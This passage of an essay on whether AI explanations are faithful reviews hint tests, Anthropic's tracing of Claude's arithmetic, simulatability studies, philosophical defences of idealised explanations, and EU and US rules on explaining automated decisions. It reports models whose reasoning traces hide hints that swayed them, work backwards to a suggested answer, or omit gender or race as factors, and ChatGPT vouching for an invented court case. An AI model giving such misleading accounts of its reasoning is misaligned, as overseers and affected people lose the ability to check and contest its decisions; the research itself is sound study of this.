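But people can understand an explanation without approving of it. Doctors object to "Asthma lowered the score" because they understand it. Developers can use plainer words, or ask readers what an explanation means to them, without asking whether they agree with it. Understanding and approval are harder to separate when an explanation has to be short, because someone must decide which reasons to leave out, and readers will probably find the familiar ones clearer.

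Jacovi and Goldberg accept part of this reply. They argue that faithfulness alone is insufficient because people read intentions into an explanation. Someone who sees highlighted words may assume that the model first summarised the text and then made a decision, when the selector had already decided. They therefore want explanations that work the way readers will assume they do, which they call *aligned faithfulness*.

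Their proposed design reverses the order of the steps. The model first classifies the whole text, then selects words as evidence for its decision, and finally checks that those words lead to the same decision. Readers can then treat the highlights as evidence selected after the decision. The explanation of the Iran review would still pass the check if "Iran" had caused the model's decision but "disappointed" was also enough to make it answer "negative".

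## Do language models' accounts of their own answers reflect how they reached them?

A language model can give its reasons before or after its answer. The order matters because the model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so it can change that answer. A self-explanation written afterwards can only describe a decision already made. Sun therefore treats the two as different forms of explanation.

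A trace can come before the answer and still be unfaithful, because the model may ignore it. Suppose a trace works out the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm by finding the long side, 13 cm, and adding the three sides to get 30. A researcher can change the 13 to 14 and let the model continue. If the model now answers 31, it was using that step, but if it still answers 30, it got there some other way. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts such errors into traces and argues that the difficulty of the task affects whether a model uses its trace, presumably because a model can solve an easy problem without one.

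A self-explanation written after the answer has no such step to alter, so researchers have to compare it with the model's behaviour or its internal workings. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that asking for an explanation can influence the decision, in which case the explanation may describe a decision the model would not otherwise have made.

### The hint test

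In the hint test, a researcher asks a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time adding a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model answers B the first time and C the second, the added sentence caused the switch, because nothing else changed. The researcher can then check whether the reasoning trace mentions the professor. Usually nobody knows a model's real reasons, but in this test the researcher has supplied one of them.

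*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The tester hints at an answer picked at random from the options the model did not choose, and counts only the questions on which the model switches to that answer. If the model switches on 30 questions out of 100 and mentions the hint in 6 of those traces, the tester classes the other 24 traces as unfaithful, a rate of 24 out of 30, or 80%.

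Miles Turpin and colleagues published the best-known early test in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turpin's team arranged the options in a prompt so that the right one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B when it was wrong and argued for it in detail, without ever mentioning the pattern in their reasoning. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

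*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports hint tests on newer models, which had learned to write long traces. According to Barez and colleagues, the study found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites the same study for a rate below 20%. Both accounts can be right if the rate varied with the kind of hint and was below 20% in many settings but higher on average.

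In tests by James Chua and Owain Evans, also described by Barez and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning. The difference suggests that such training helps. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% with other hints, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

Faithfulness also depends on how the hint reaches the model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models from eight families, using cues that either stated a preference or implied it, placed either in the user's message or in text returned by a software tool. All 15 models gave more faithful traces for explicit cues than for implied ones, and for cues in the user's message than for cues in the tool's output. More reasoning effort raised the faithfulness scores of OpenAI's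 open-weight GPT-OSS models but did not close either gap. This is a problem for anyone supervising a model that works as an agent, because such a model gets much of its information from tools.

### Adding 36 and 59

A hint test compares the trace with a cause that researchers planted. Anthropic has also compared self-explanations with what happens inside a model. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Researchers traced two parallel routes. One estimates the total at around 92, and the other works out only the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. The model combines the two and answers 95.

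When asked how it got 95, the model gives the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. This is partly right, since one route does depend on 6 and 9 making a number that ends in 5. But the researchers found an estimate in place of the carried 1.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such a guide. If so, it gives the reason a person would give, like the text generator trained on human players' explanations.

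The same research found a reasoning trace that did not reflect how the model reached its answer. When asked for the square root of 0.64, the model wrote steps that matched its internal calculation. Another problem asked for 5 times the cosine of a large number, which the model could not easily work out. When the prompt included a wrong hint that the answer was 4, the model worked backwards. Since 4 divided by 5 is 0.8, it wrote that the cosine was 0.8, then multiplied 0.8 by 5. The trace reads like an ordinary calculation ending in 4. The model may well have used the written 0.8 in the final multiplication, so a trace can help produce an answer without showing where that answer came from.

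These are a few hand-picked cases from one model. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it reveals may be an artefact of the tools. It also says that a person needs several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. The cases show that a model can misdescribe how it reached an answer, but not how often this happens.

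### Is a trace unfaithful if it leaves out the hint?

Barez and colleagues conclude from evidence of this kind that a reasoning trace is not, by itself, an explanation of the model. They require a faithful trace to be sound reasoning, to affect the answer, and to disclose all the relevant causes. (The demand for soundness is stricter than the usual definition. A trace that accurately reported a silly line of reasoning would fail it.)

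Besides hints, their case relies on traces in which the model corrects its mistakes without comment. In one, the model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" and gets the right perimeter. Following the written steps would have given a different answer, so the model must have found the 13 in some way that the trace omits. In another example, deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace about the square root of 144 doesn't change the model's answer of 12.

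Barez and colleagues think the design of these models partly explains such cases. A language model may recall a fact, run a calculation and match a familiar pattern at once, but a reasoning trace is a single sequence of text and can describe only one of these processes. The researchers also found that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using reasoning traces presented the traces as a way to interpret models. Among papers on autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, 17 of 27 did.

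Zaman and Srivastava reply that the hint test treats incomplete traces as unfaithful. Any short account of a large computation must leave things out, and a trace that omits the professor's opinion may still report other reasons accurately. They ran the hint test on three small models with three kinds of hint: the professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the prompt's formatting code, and black squares marking the suggested option. In every setting, at least 80% of the traces failed, which agrees with earlier work. They then examined the failures in three other ways.

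First, they checked whether the failed traces mattered to the answer. They replaced each trace with three dots and counted it as faithful if the answer changed. In many settings, more than 20% of the failed traces passed, and in one, up to 60% did. They also altered the model's parameters to make it unlearn one step of the trace at a time, and counted the trace as faithful if any step changed the answer. For one of the models, at least half the failed traces that they could test passed. Both tests are lenient because they show only that some of the text, or what the model knows about it, affects the answer. The text could still give a misleading account of why the model chose C.

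Next, they asked whether the model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They generated 128 traces for each question and kept the $n$ traces in which the model switched to the suggested answer. If $c$ of these mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen traces mentions it is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For the professor's opinion, this reached almost 90% at $k=16$ for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. It hardly rose for the other kinds of hint. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the traces were incomplete, and argue that it does not fit a model that is only occasionally faithful.

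But it fits such a model very well. If each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is $1-0.87^{16}$, or 89%. If each has a 0.2% chance, the figure is 3%, which would look like no rise. A user normally reads one trace, and in the first case that trace leaves out the professor 87% of the time. The counts are also unreliable because they depend on another language model to detect mentions of the hint. When Zaman and Srivastava checked its classifications against their own, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Their conclusions held when they repeated the first set of tests using only traces that contained none of the hint's words, but they report no such check for this measure.

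Their third experiment is the most informative. It separates the influence that the hint has directly from the influence that passes through the trace. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, let $c$ and $c_h$ now stand for the traces that the model writes for each, and let $p$ be the probability of the suggested answer. Averaged over questions,

$$\text{direct effect}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect effect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)$$

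As an invented example, suppose the model assigns option C a probability of 10% when it is given the plain question and its original trace. Adding the professor's opinion but keeping that trace raises the probability to 40%, a direct effect of 30 points. Removing the opinion and substituting the trace that the model wrote with the opinion present gives 35%, an indirect effect of 25 points. Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect of the professor's opinion for all three small models and all three sets of questions, even though the traces did not mention the opinion.

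So the hint influenced the answer partly through these traces. But a reader would see an argument for C and no sign that somebody's opinion had prompted it. Whether such a trace is unfaithful depends on how we read it. It may be true that the considerations it lists helped lead to C, but it is false that nothing else did, and the second claim is the one that matters to somebody checking a model for improper influences. The misleading explanations of the bail model failed in the same way, by leaving out race.

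The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that a trace can omit much of the computation and still be informative, and they want researchers to keep using traces for communication. Zaman and Srivastava argue only that omitting a hint does not prove a trace unfaithful, not that all traces are faithful. Both recommend testing how a trace affects the answer.

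### Mentioning a cue without using it

A trace can also mention cues that had no effect on the model's answer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) examines a technique that adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it acknowledges cues more often. The paper warns that this may not make the model's account more faithful. The adjustment might make the model mention such cues, or draw its attention to a misleading cue and so make it reason worse.

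*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) therefore rewards a model for mentioning a factor if and only if the factor changed its decision. The reward approximates an existing measure, the correlation across a whole dataset between how much factors influence decisions and whether the model mentions them. In an invented example, a researcher adds a fact to a question in each of 100 cases. The fact changes the decision in 30 cases and makes no difference in the other 70.

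| | Mentions of the 30 facts that mattered | Mentions of the 70 that didn't | Score on a hint test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that mentions nearly everything | 27 | 63 | 90% | 0 |
| Selective model | 24 | 7 | 80% | 0.69 |

The first model scores higher on the hint test because the test counts only the 30 facts that mattered. But that model mentions a fact 90% of the time whether or not the fact affected its answer, so a mention doesn't help a reader tell whether it did.

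### Predicting a model's other answers

Hint tests are also becoming less practical because newer models increasingly ignore planted hints, leaving researchers few changed answers to examine. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Harry Mayne, Justin Singh Kang and colleagues therefore measure how much an explanation helps others predict the model's answers to similar questions.

They took questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon resign, and which people a self-driving car should hit if its brakes fail. For most datasets, they paired each question with another real case that differed in at most two facts, 7,000 pairs in all. Each of 18 models answered the first question and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the second question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it.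 The *normalised simulatability gain* is

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the predictors' average accuracy. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%. That is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, a gain of 34.7%. A gain of 100% would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain would mean that they did more harm than good.

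Averaged across subjects, all 18 models had positive gains, from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Both are small models, and beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. Gains also varied widely by subject, from 42.8% for diabetes to only 6.0% for the car crashes, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%.

Mayne and colleagues also compared explanations with reasoning traces for the Qwen 3 models and found that the explanations were consistently more useful to the predictors. The traces were over five times as long on average (722 words against 135), which may have made the important facts harder to find. A trace may influence a model's answer more than an explanation does and still be less useful for predicting its next answer.

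A sensible explanation might help the predictors regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
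| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on how recently she had joined, and Sonnet's on her low pay for her age and education. For an otherwise similar employee with a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company, GPT-5.2 changed its prediction and Sonnet did not. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' answers for this second employee when they saw each model's own explanation, but got both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

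The advantage is small but appeared in all five model families, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model has no access to the process that generated its output. Part of the advantage could come from the model's access to its own reasoning trace, but the Gemma 3 models also showed the advantage, and they write no separate trace.

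The table also shows that little of the gain depends on self-knowledge. Explanations from another family of models provided between 88% and 95% of it, so an outsider who had seen the answer could have written most of what helped the predictors. That part of the gain still has some value, because models that give the same answer often have similar reasons for it.

### When every predictor is wrong

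Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five predictors get the second answer wrong after reading it. This happened about 5% to 15% of the time, depending on the model, and in roughly 7% of cases for the most capable models.

In one case, a self-driving car can continue into a barrier, killing the two male doctors, male executive and other man inside it, or swerve and kill four women with the same occupations who are crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. Opus cited a principle of not taking active measures to harm people, and GPT-5.2 wrote that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving. When the researchers put the women in the car and the men on the crossing, both models chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Neither model's initial explanation had given gender as a reason.

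One reversal could be chance, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. Repeated runs of two other models suggested that this inconsistency accounts for only a minority of the errors. The figure of 5% to 15% counts every case in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, including any in which they would have been wrong without it. It therefore overstates how often explanations turned a right prediction into a wrong one, though it does measure how often they failed to prevent a unanimous mistake.

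The misleading explanations do not seem to be mainly an attempt to hide prejudice. In predictions of people's incomes, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make a highly misleading explanation more likely, but changing their education or occupation did. Individual cases can still look like hidden prejudice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a white woman who had never married, citing her executive job, then predicted a low one for a black divorced woman with the same job. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both changed at once, it is unclear which mattered.

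### Right predictions from wrong reasons

Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can predict a model's answers well while naming the wrong feature. Suppose a model judges whether breast cancer will return by whether the patient has gone through menopause, but its explanation cites her age. Among 100 similar patients, age and menopause might lead to the same answer for 90. Someone who believes the explanation will then predict the model's answer correctly 90 times. If they would have been right 72 times without it, the explanation eliminates 18 of their 28 errors. That gain of $18/28$, or 64%, is higher than the overall gain of any model in the study.

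Using realistic cases makes this easier. Mayne and colleagues object to earlier tests that changed one fact at a time and produced impossible people, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. They are right that a model's answer about such a patient may mean little, but she is also the kind of patient who would show whether the model relies on age or on menopause. Real patients in their fifties can differ in menopause alone, so Mayne and colleagues' method can catch some of these mistakes, but it will miss others when two facts nearly always change together.

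Arithmetic is the clearest example. Someone who believed that Claude carries the 1 would predict every correct answer it gives to other sums, even though Anthropic found that Claude uses a different method. A high gain is therefore evidence of what a model will do. It is evidence of how the model does it only if the test includes cases where the stated reason and other explanations predict different answers.

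The size of the gain also depends on the predictor. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the five predictors, improved by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. Part of the improvement came from cases where the model's answer had stayed the same. Predictors wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of these cases without the explanation and in 12% to 20% with it.

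A later study, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), gave five predictors a transcript of a model's behaviour, with or without the model's explanation. The explanations did not improve predictions for Qwen3-8B, which had a gain of 29% in the study by Mayne and colleagues, or for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The paper suggests that the results may conflict because the two studies used different tasks. Training the two models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the trained models gave confident, detailed and often wrong descriptions of what would change their behaviour.

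A language model acting as the predictor may also ignore the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) argues. If it ignores the explanation completely, its accuracy will be the same with and without it, so this can't easily create a false gain, but it could hide a real one. That is a possible reason for the null result with the untrained models. The predictors did not ignore explanations altogether, however, because they responded to those from the trained models.

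Nearly all these experiments tested models that had no incentive to misreport their reasons. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for a model with such an incentive.

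## Can an unfaithful explanation still be acceptable?

Falsely believing that Claude adds by carrying the 1 does no harm to someone who only wants to predict its sums. Several philosophers and computer scientists defend unfaithful explanations on similar grounds. Their arguments succeed for some uses of an explanation, but they don't help someone who needs to know why a model rejected their loan application.

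### False models in science

Rudin objected that a surrogate must sometimes be wrong about the model it explains. Boris Babic and colleagues called such explanations "fool's gold" because they give people a false impression of understanding. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) concedes that LIME's linear model computes a different function from the network it explains and sometimes makes different predictions. But he argues that it can still give people significant understanding, because good scientific models have the same defects.

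The standard example is the ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$, which relates a gas's pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ to the amount of gas $n$ ($R$ is a constant). The law treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. The van der Waals equation corrects both errors:

$$\left(P+\frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V-nb)=nRT$$

Here $a$ accounts for the attraction between molecules and $b$ for the space they take up. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the two equations give pressures that differ by less than half a percent. In a quarter of a litre, the simple law gives 98 atmospheres and the corrected one 61. Physicists know roughly when the simple law will fail, so they know when to stop using it.

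Other useful models are much further from the truth. Vampire bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for bats that have not, which is strange behaviour for natural selection to produce. Biologists explain it with a repeated game in which bats do better in the long run by sharing with others that share. The model assumes that bats reproduce asexually and that their population is infinite. These assumptions remove the effects of chance, so biologists can see the effect of reciprocity by itself.

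Fleisher thinks LIME simplifies in the same ways. For a refused loan, it produces a short list of factors that an applicant can understand. It gives some factors a weight of zero, which signals that they are unimportant. It also leaves out what would happen if the application were very different, because applicants mostly want to know about changes they could realistically make.

The comparison fails when an explanation gives a factor a value of zero. Fleisher writes that a competent user will recognise the zero as false and take it as a sign that the factor hardly matters. A physicist does know that molecules attract one another, but a loan applicant who sees a chart with no bar for race can't tell whether the model didn't use race or the chart left it out. The bat model leaves out real causes so that biologists can concentrate on the one that interests them, whereas the explanations of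 the bail model left out the real cause that most interested the law students.

Fleisher claims only that there is no objection in principle to methods like LIME. Fleisher admits that successful uses may be rare at the moment, and different methods often give different explanations of the same output.

### Telling idealisation from deception

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts the comparison with science and asks why only some false models are acceptable. For example, in 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, RIVM assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms spread much further in the model. This put too much of the blame on farms, and RIVM later removed the assumption.

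Philosophers call a deliberate distortion in a model an *idealisation*. Sullivan adopts the view that an idealisation is legitimate if it distorts only what makes no difference to the result. The attraction between gas molecules makes almost no difference at low pressure, but how far nitrogen travels from a road matters a lot to anyone asking who caused the pollution.

Sullivan suggests several ways to apply this standard to explanations. Let $b$ be the model, $e$ the predictions that the explanation gives, $X$ the full set of input features and $I_e$ the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Two of the proposed rules are

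$$\text{map: } b(x)=e(x)\text{ for every input }x$$

$$\text{elimination: } b(X-Y)=b(X)\text{ for every }Y\subset I_e$$

The map rule requires perfect fidelity. The elimination rule requires that removing any combination of the features the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the decision unchanged. The misleading explanation in Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof satisfies the map rule on every input that can occur, but it fails the elimination rule because it treats $x_2$, the only feature the model uses, as irrelevant.

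Sullivan knows of no experiment that tests elimination. The sufficiency score of DeYoung and colleagues comes fairly close, but the tester deletes all the unselected features at once. With ten supposedly irrelevant features, a full test would have to try 1,023 combinations, and many of the resulting inputs would be as unnatural as the broken sentences in erasure tests. An explanation that listed every feature would pass automatically, so the standard must also require the smallest adequate list.

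Sullivan concludes that LIME often fails by this standard, as does SHAP, a method that divides the credit for an output among the features. Sullivan bases this judgement on earlier studies, including one in which researchers got both methods to hide the most important feature. A method can deceive people without anybody intending it to. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, traces deceptive explanations to technical limits, human biases and organisational priorities as well as to malice.

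Whether an unfaithful explanation is acceptable also depends on what its readers know. The gas law works partly because the people who use it generally know enough physics to see where it is false. Few borrowers can see where an explanation of a credit score is false, so Sullivan wants whoever presents the explanation to make its purpose and limits clear.

One of Sullivan's cases is advice on how to reverse a decision. Suppose a model refuses a woman a loan mainly because of her gender, and the bank writes that it would have approved her if she had owed €2,000 less. That may be true, and she may be glad to know it. Sullivan thinks such advice can legitimately omit the main reason for the decision, as long as the bank makes clear that it is not explaining the decision.

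The advice must still be right about what would happen if someone followed it. If the bank tells an applicant to earn more, and she changes jobs to do so, her time with her current employer drops to zero and the model may reject her again. According to a survey that Sullivan cites, most methods for generating advice are not designed to account for such connections.

Sullivan's permission is narrower than it may sound. A bank whose model discriminates against women could send accurate, properly labelled advice to every woman it refused, and none of them would learn why the bank had refused them.

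### How people explain themselves

People misreport their own reasons too. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, people judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

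Sarkar (2024) points out in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that people rarely describe the psychological or neural mechanisms behind their actions, yet their explanations are still useful in everyday communication. It would be odd to demand more of a machine in an ordinary conversation.

But a human reason is valuable partly because others can hold the person to it later. If a manager says that she promoted somebody for his sales figures, her staff can hold her to that next year, when somebody else has the best figures. Her statement can shape her later decisions even if it misdescribes the first one. Nothing obliges an ordinary model's next output to agree with its last explanation. In practice there is some agreement, which is why explanations helped the predictors in the study by Mayne and colleagues.

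We also stop relying on people's own accounts when enough is at stake. If the manager is accused of discrimination, her sincere belief that she went by sales figures doesn't settle the matter, and investigators will want to see whom she promoted and whom she passed over. Nisbett and Wilson's finding is a good reason to check people's accounts this way, so it is hardly a reason to demand less evidence about models.

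### Arguments that readers can check

Suppose a language model answers that 8,051 is not prime because 83 × 97 = 8,051. Anyone can check the multiplication, and the argument is equally good whether the model tried one factor after another, remembered the answer or made a lucky guess. The same is true of any mathematical proof. A reader who only wants to know whether the answer is right needs a *justification*, which gives grounds for believing it, rather than a causal account of how the model reached it.

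Sarkar would treat most self-explanations this way. If a program turns a request into a spreadsheet formula, the user needs to know what the formula does, and a description of the language model's mechanism would distract from that. Sarkar proposes that a model asked to explain itself should first state that it cannot do so, then offer arguments for and against its answer.

The proposed disclaimer goes a little too far. Sarkar argues that a self-explanation cannot reflect how the model produced its answer, because the model writes it in a separate run, without information about the earlier one. But Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour slightly better than explanations from other models. This small advantage does not undermine Sarkar's case for treating self-explanations as arguments.

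In a related proposal, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that researchers should judge self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions and act on them. For example, a language model could set out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. Different models could also argue for different views, with a person deciding between them. This is an opinion paper, with no experiment showing that people would decide better.

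Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", which seems to contradict their advice to treat self-explanations as arguments. The two claims can both be right because they apply to different uses. A doctor who weighs the clinical evidence acts on facts she can look up, so it doesn't matter whether those facts influenced the model. But Herrewijnen and colleagues also want self-explanations to help people audit models and contest automated decisions, and their warning applies to those uses.

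Checking also takes effort and knowledge. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was and could be found in legal databases. A search would have immediately shown that this was false. Most participants in the experiment by Palod and colleagues had a harder time checking, because they could not have solved the problems themselves.

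Few decisions about people can be justified as completely as the answer to a multiplication. Suppose a bank tells a woman it refused her a loan because she once missed a payment. She did miss it, and that is a sensible reason to refuse a loan, but the bank approved a man with the same record. Someone would have to compare the two cases to see that something else decided hers.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, defends the broader claim that explanations can provide publicly acceptable reasons for a model's output even when people are unsure what caused it. Peters notes that conclusions in human science are never certain either. This is a fair defence of offering an explanation that might be unfaithful, but a much weaker defence of offering one known to be false.

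### Readers who need the actual grounds

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation that is helpful and completely unfaithful. A program displays a heatmap over text that a model has classified. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones.

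A red or green light would have helped these users just as much, without making any false claim about the model. The false claim would mislead a developer who read the heatmaps. She would conclude that commas cause the model's mistakes and remove the punctuation from its training data, but the model would still make the same mistakes.

Jacovi and Goldberg's other example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. The explanation could mislead her. Suppose the average defendant has a 30% risk of reoffending. The model predicts 57% for this defendant, adding 25 percentage points because he is 19 and 2 because he missed a court hearing, but the explanation mentions only the hearing.

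His lawyer proves that he was in hospital that day. The judge reasonably concludes that the score is inflated and treats him as an average defendant. But the model would have given him 55% without the missed hearing, so she has made a large correction for something that barely affected the score. She might also decide that his youth makes him a greater risk and count it against him, not knowing that the score already includes it. His lawyer has had no reason to argue that a court shouldn't hold his age against him.

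Approximate faithfulness may not be enough here. An explanation method that is faithful for most defendants, and therefore scores well, could still misdescribe how the model treated this one.

Fleisher's defence of idealised models has the same limit. Fleisher writes that if a lender tells an applicant it refused the loan because of low income, low income must have been the actual reason. The lender fails to respect the applicant's right to an explanation if the stated reason is false, or if it is true but the applicant can't understand it.

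### What the law requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with an explanation of this kind in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts equal weight. The information it supplied, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good.

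The Austrian court handling the case saw clear signs that this information was false. It worried that the right to an explanation would be useless if companies could satisfy it with false ones. Lipton had asked in 2016 how anyone could prove that an explanation was correct and not merely appeasing, and a court-appointed expert proposed a way to check. Besides the customer's data and the formula, the agency should give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers. She could then check whether the stated method really produced such scores.

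The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people in her position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. This right is mainly meant to let people contest automated decisions, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons. The Court added that a company cannot meet this requirement by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

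The ruling therefore requires explanations to be both faithful and understandable. An explanation that hid the use of race, as two of the bail model's explanations did, would not describe the principles actually applied. A company that objects that the information includes a trade secret must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

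Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to demand an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must clearly describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III of the act, including credit assessment and employment.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027 but did not amend Article 86. *Article 113* of the act, which sets the dates, makes no exception for Article 86, so on a literal reading the right has applied since 2 August 2026.

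However, the postponed rules include those that determine which systems count as high-risk. A lender could argue that until they apply, Article 86 covers no systems. The act also exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) If courts decide that this exemption extends to Article 86, a private bank could keep using its present credit model without ever having to explain its decisions under the act. For fully automated decisions, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim.

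The American rule that credit refusals must state the factors actually considered or scored is older and more specific. The official interpretation has long used "age of automobile" as an example. A lender that scored this factor must disclose it as a reason for refusal even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. So the lender may not substitute a more convincing false reason. But it does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so a faithful notice can still confuse the applicant.

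### Matching the explanation to its use

Whether an unfaithful explanation is acceptable depends on what it is presented as and what the reader will use it for. It has to be true in the respects the reader is relying on.

| Presented as | What the reader wants to do | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| An argument for the answer | Decide whether the answer is right | The argument is sound, and the reader is able to check it |
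| Advice | Get a different decision next time | Following the advice would change the model's output |
| A simplified description of the model | Predict what the model will do | The predictions are right for the cases the reader will meet |
| The reason for a decision | Contest the decision, repair the model or look for discrimination | The model used the stated factors, and no important factor is missing |

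Only the last row requires the explanation to name the model's actual grounds. The earlier example attributed a pneumonia patient's lower score to his stable vital signs, when the real cause was his asthma. As an explanation of the score, this is false and dangerous. A program could instead present his stable vital signs as a reason to treat him at home. If they are stable, that is a legitimate argument, and a doctor can weigh it against his asthma. But it will still mislead her if she assumes that the model has already weighed the asthma correctly.

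Labels may not prevent this. In the study by Han and colleagues, doctors tended to rely on medically sensible heatmaps even when a score marked the heatmaps as unfaithful. Sarkar cites evidence that small prompts can make people read and reason more carefully, but did not test the proposed disclaimer. People also mistake other kinds of text for causal accounts. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants made this mistake with one-sided arguments that a different model had written.

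Readers may also use an explanation in ways its author did not intend. A refused applicant might keep the bank's advice about her debts and later quote it in a complaint as the reason for the refusal. If she asked why the bank refused her, the bank should expect her to treat its reply as the reason. An American lender that sent only advice, however clearly labelled, would not meet its legal duty to give reasons.

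## How should the quality of an explanation be evaluated?

An explanation of why a model made a decision has to be true of the model and help the person who reads it. Researchers disagree about which of these to measure. Some compare explanations with the model without involving people, while others think an explanation is good if it helps people do something. An evaluation needs to include both kinds of evidence and keep them separate.

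### Jacovi and Goldberg's five guidelines

Jacovi and Goldberg offer five guidelines for evaluating faithfulness. The first is to state whether an evaluation measures faithfulness or plausibility, and to use a method that suits that choice.

Researchers who want to measure faithfulness should not ask people how good an explanation is, because ratings measure plausibility, however many raters there are. If a hundred doctors agree that stable vital signs are a sensible reason for a low risk score, their agreement doesn't show that the model based the score on vital signs.

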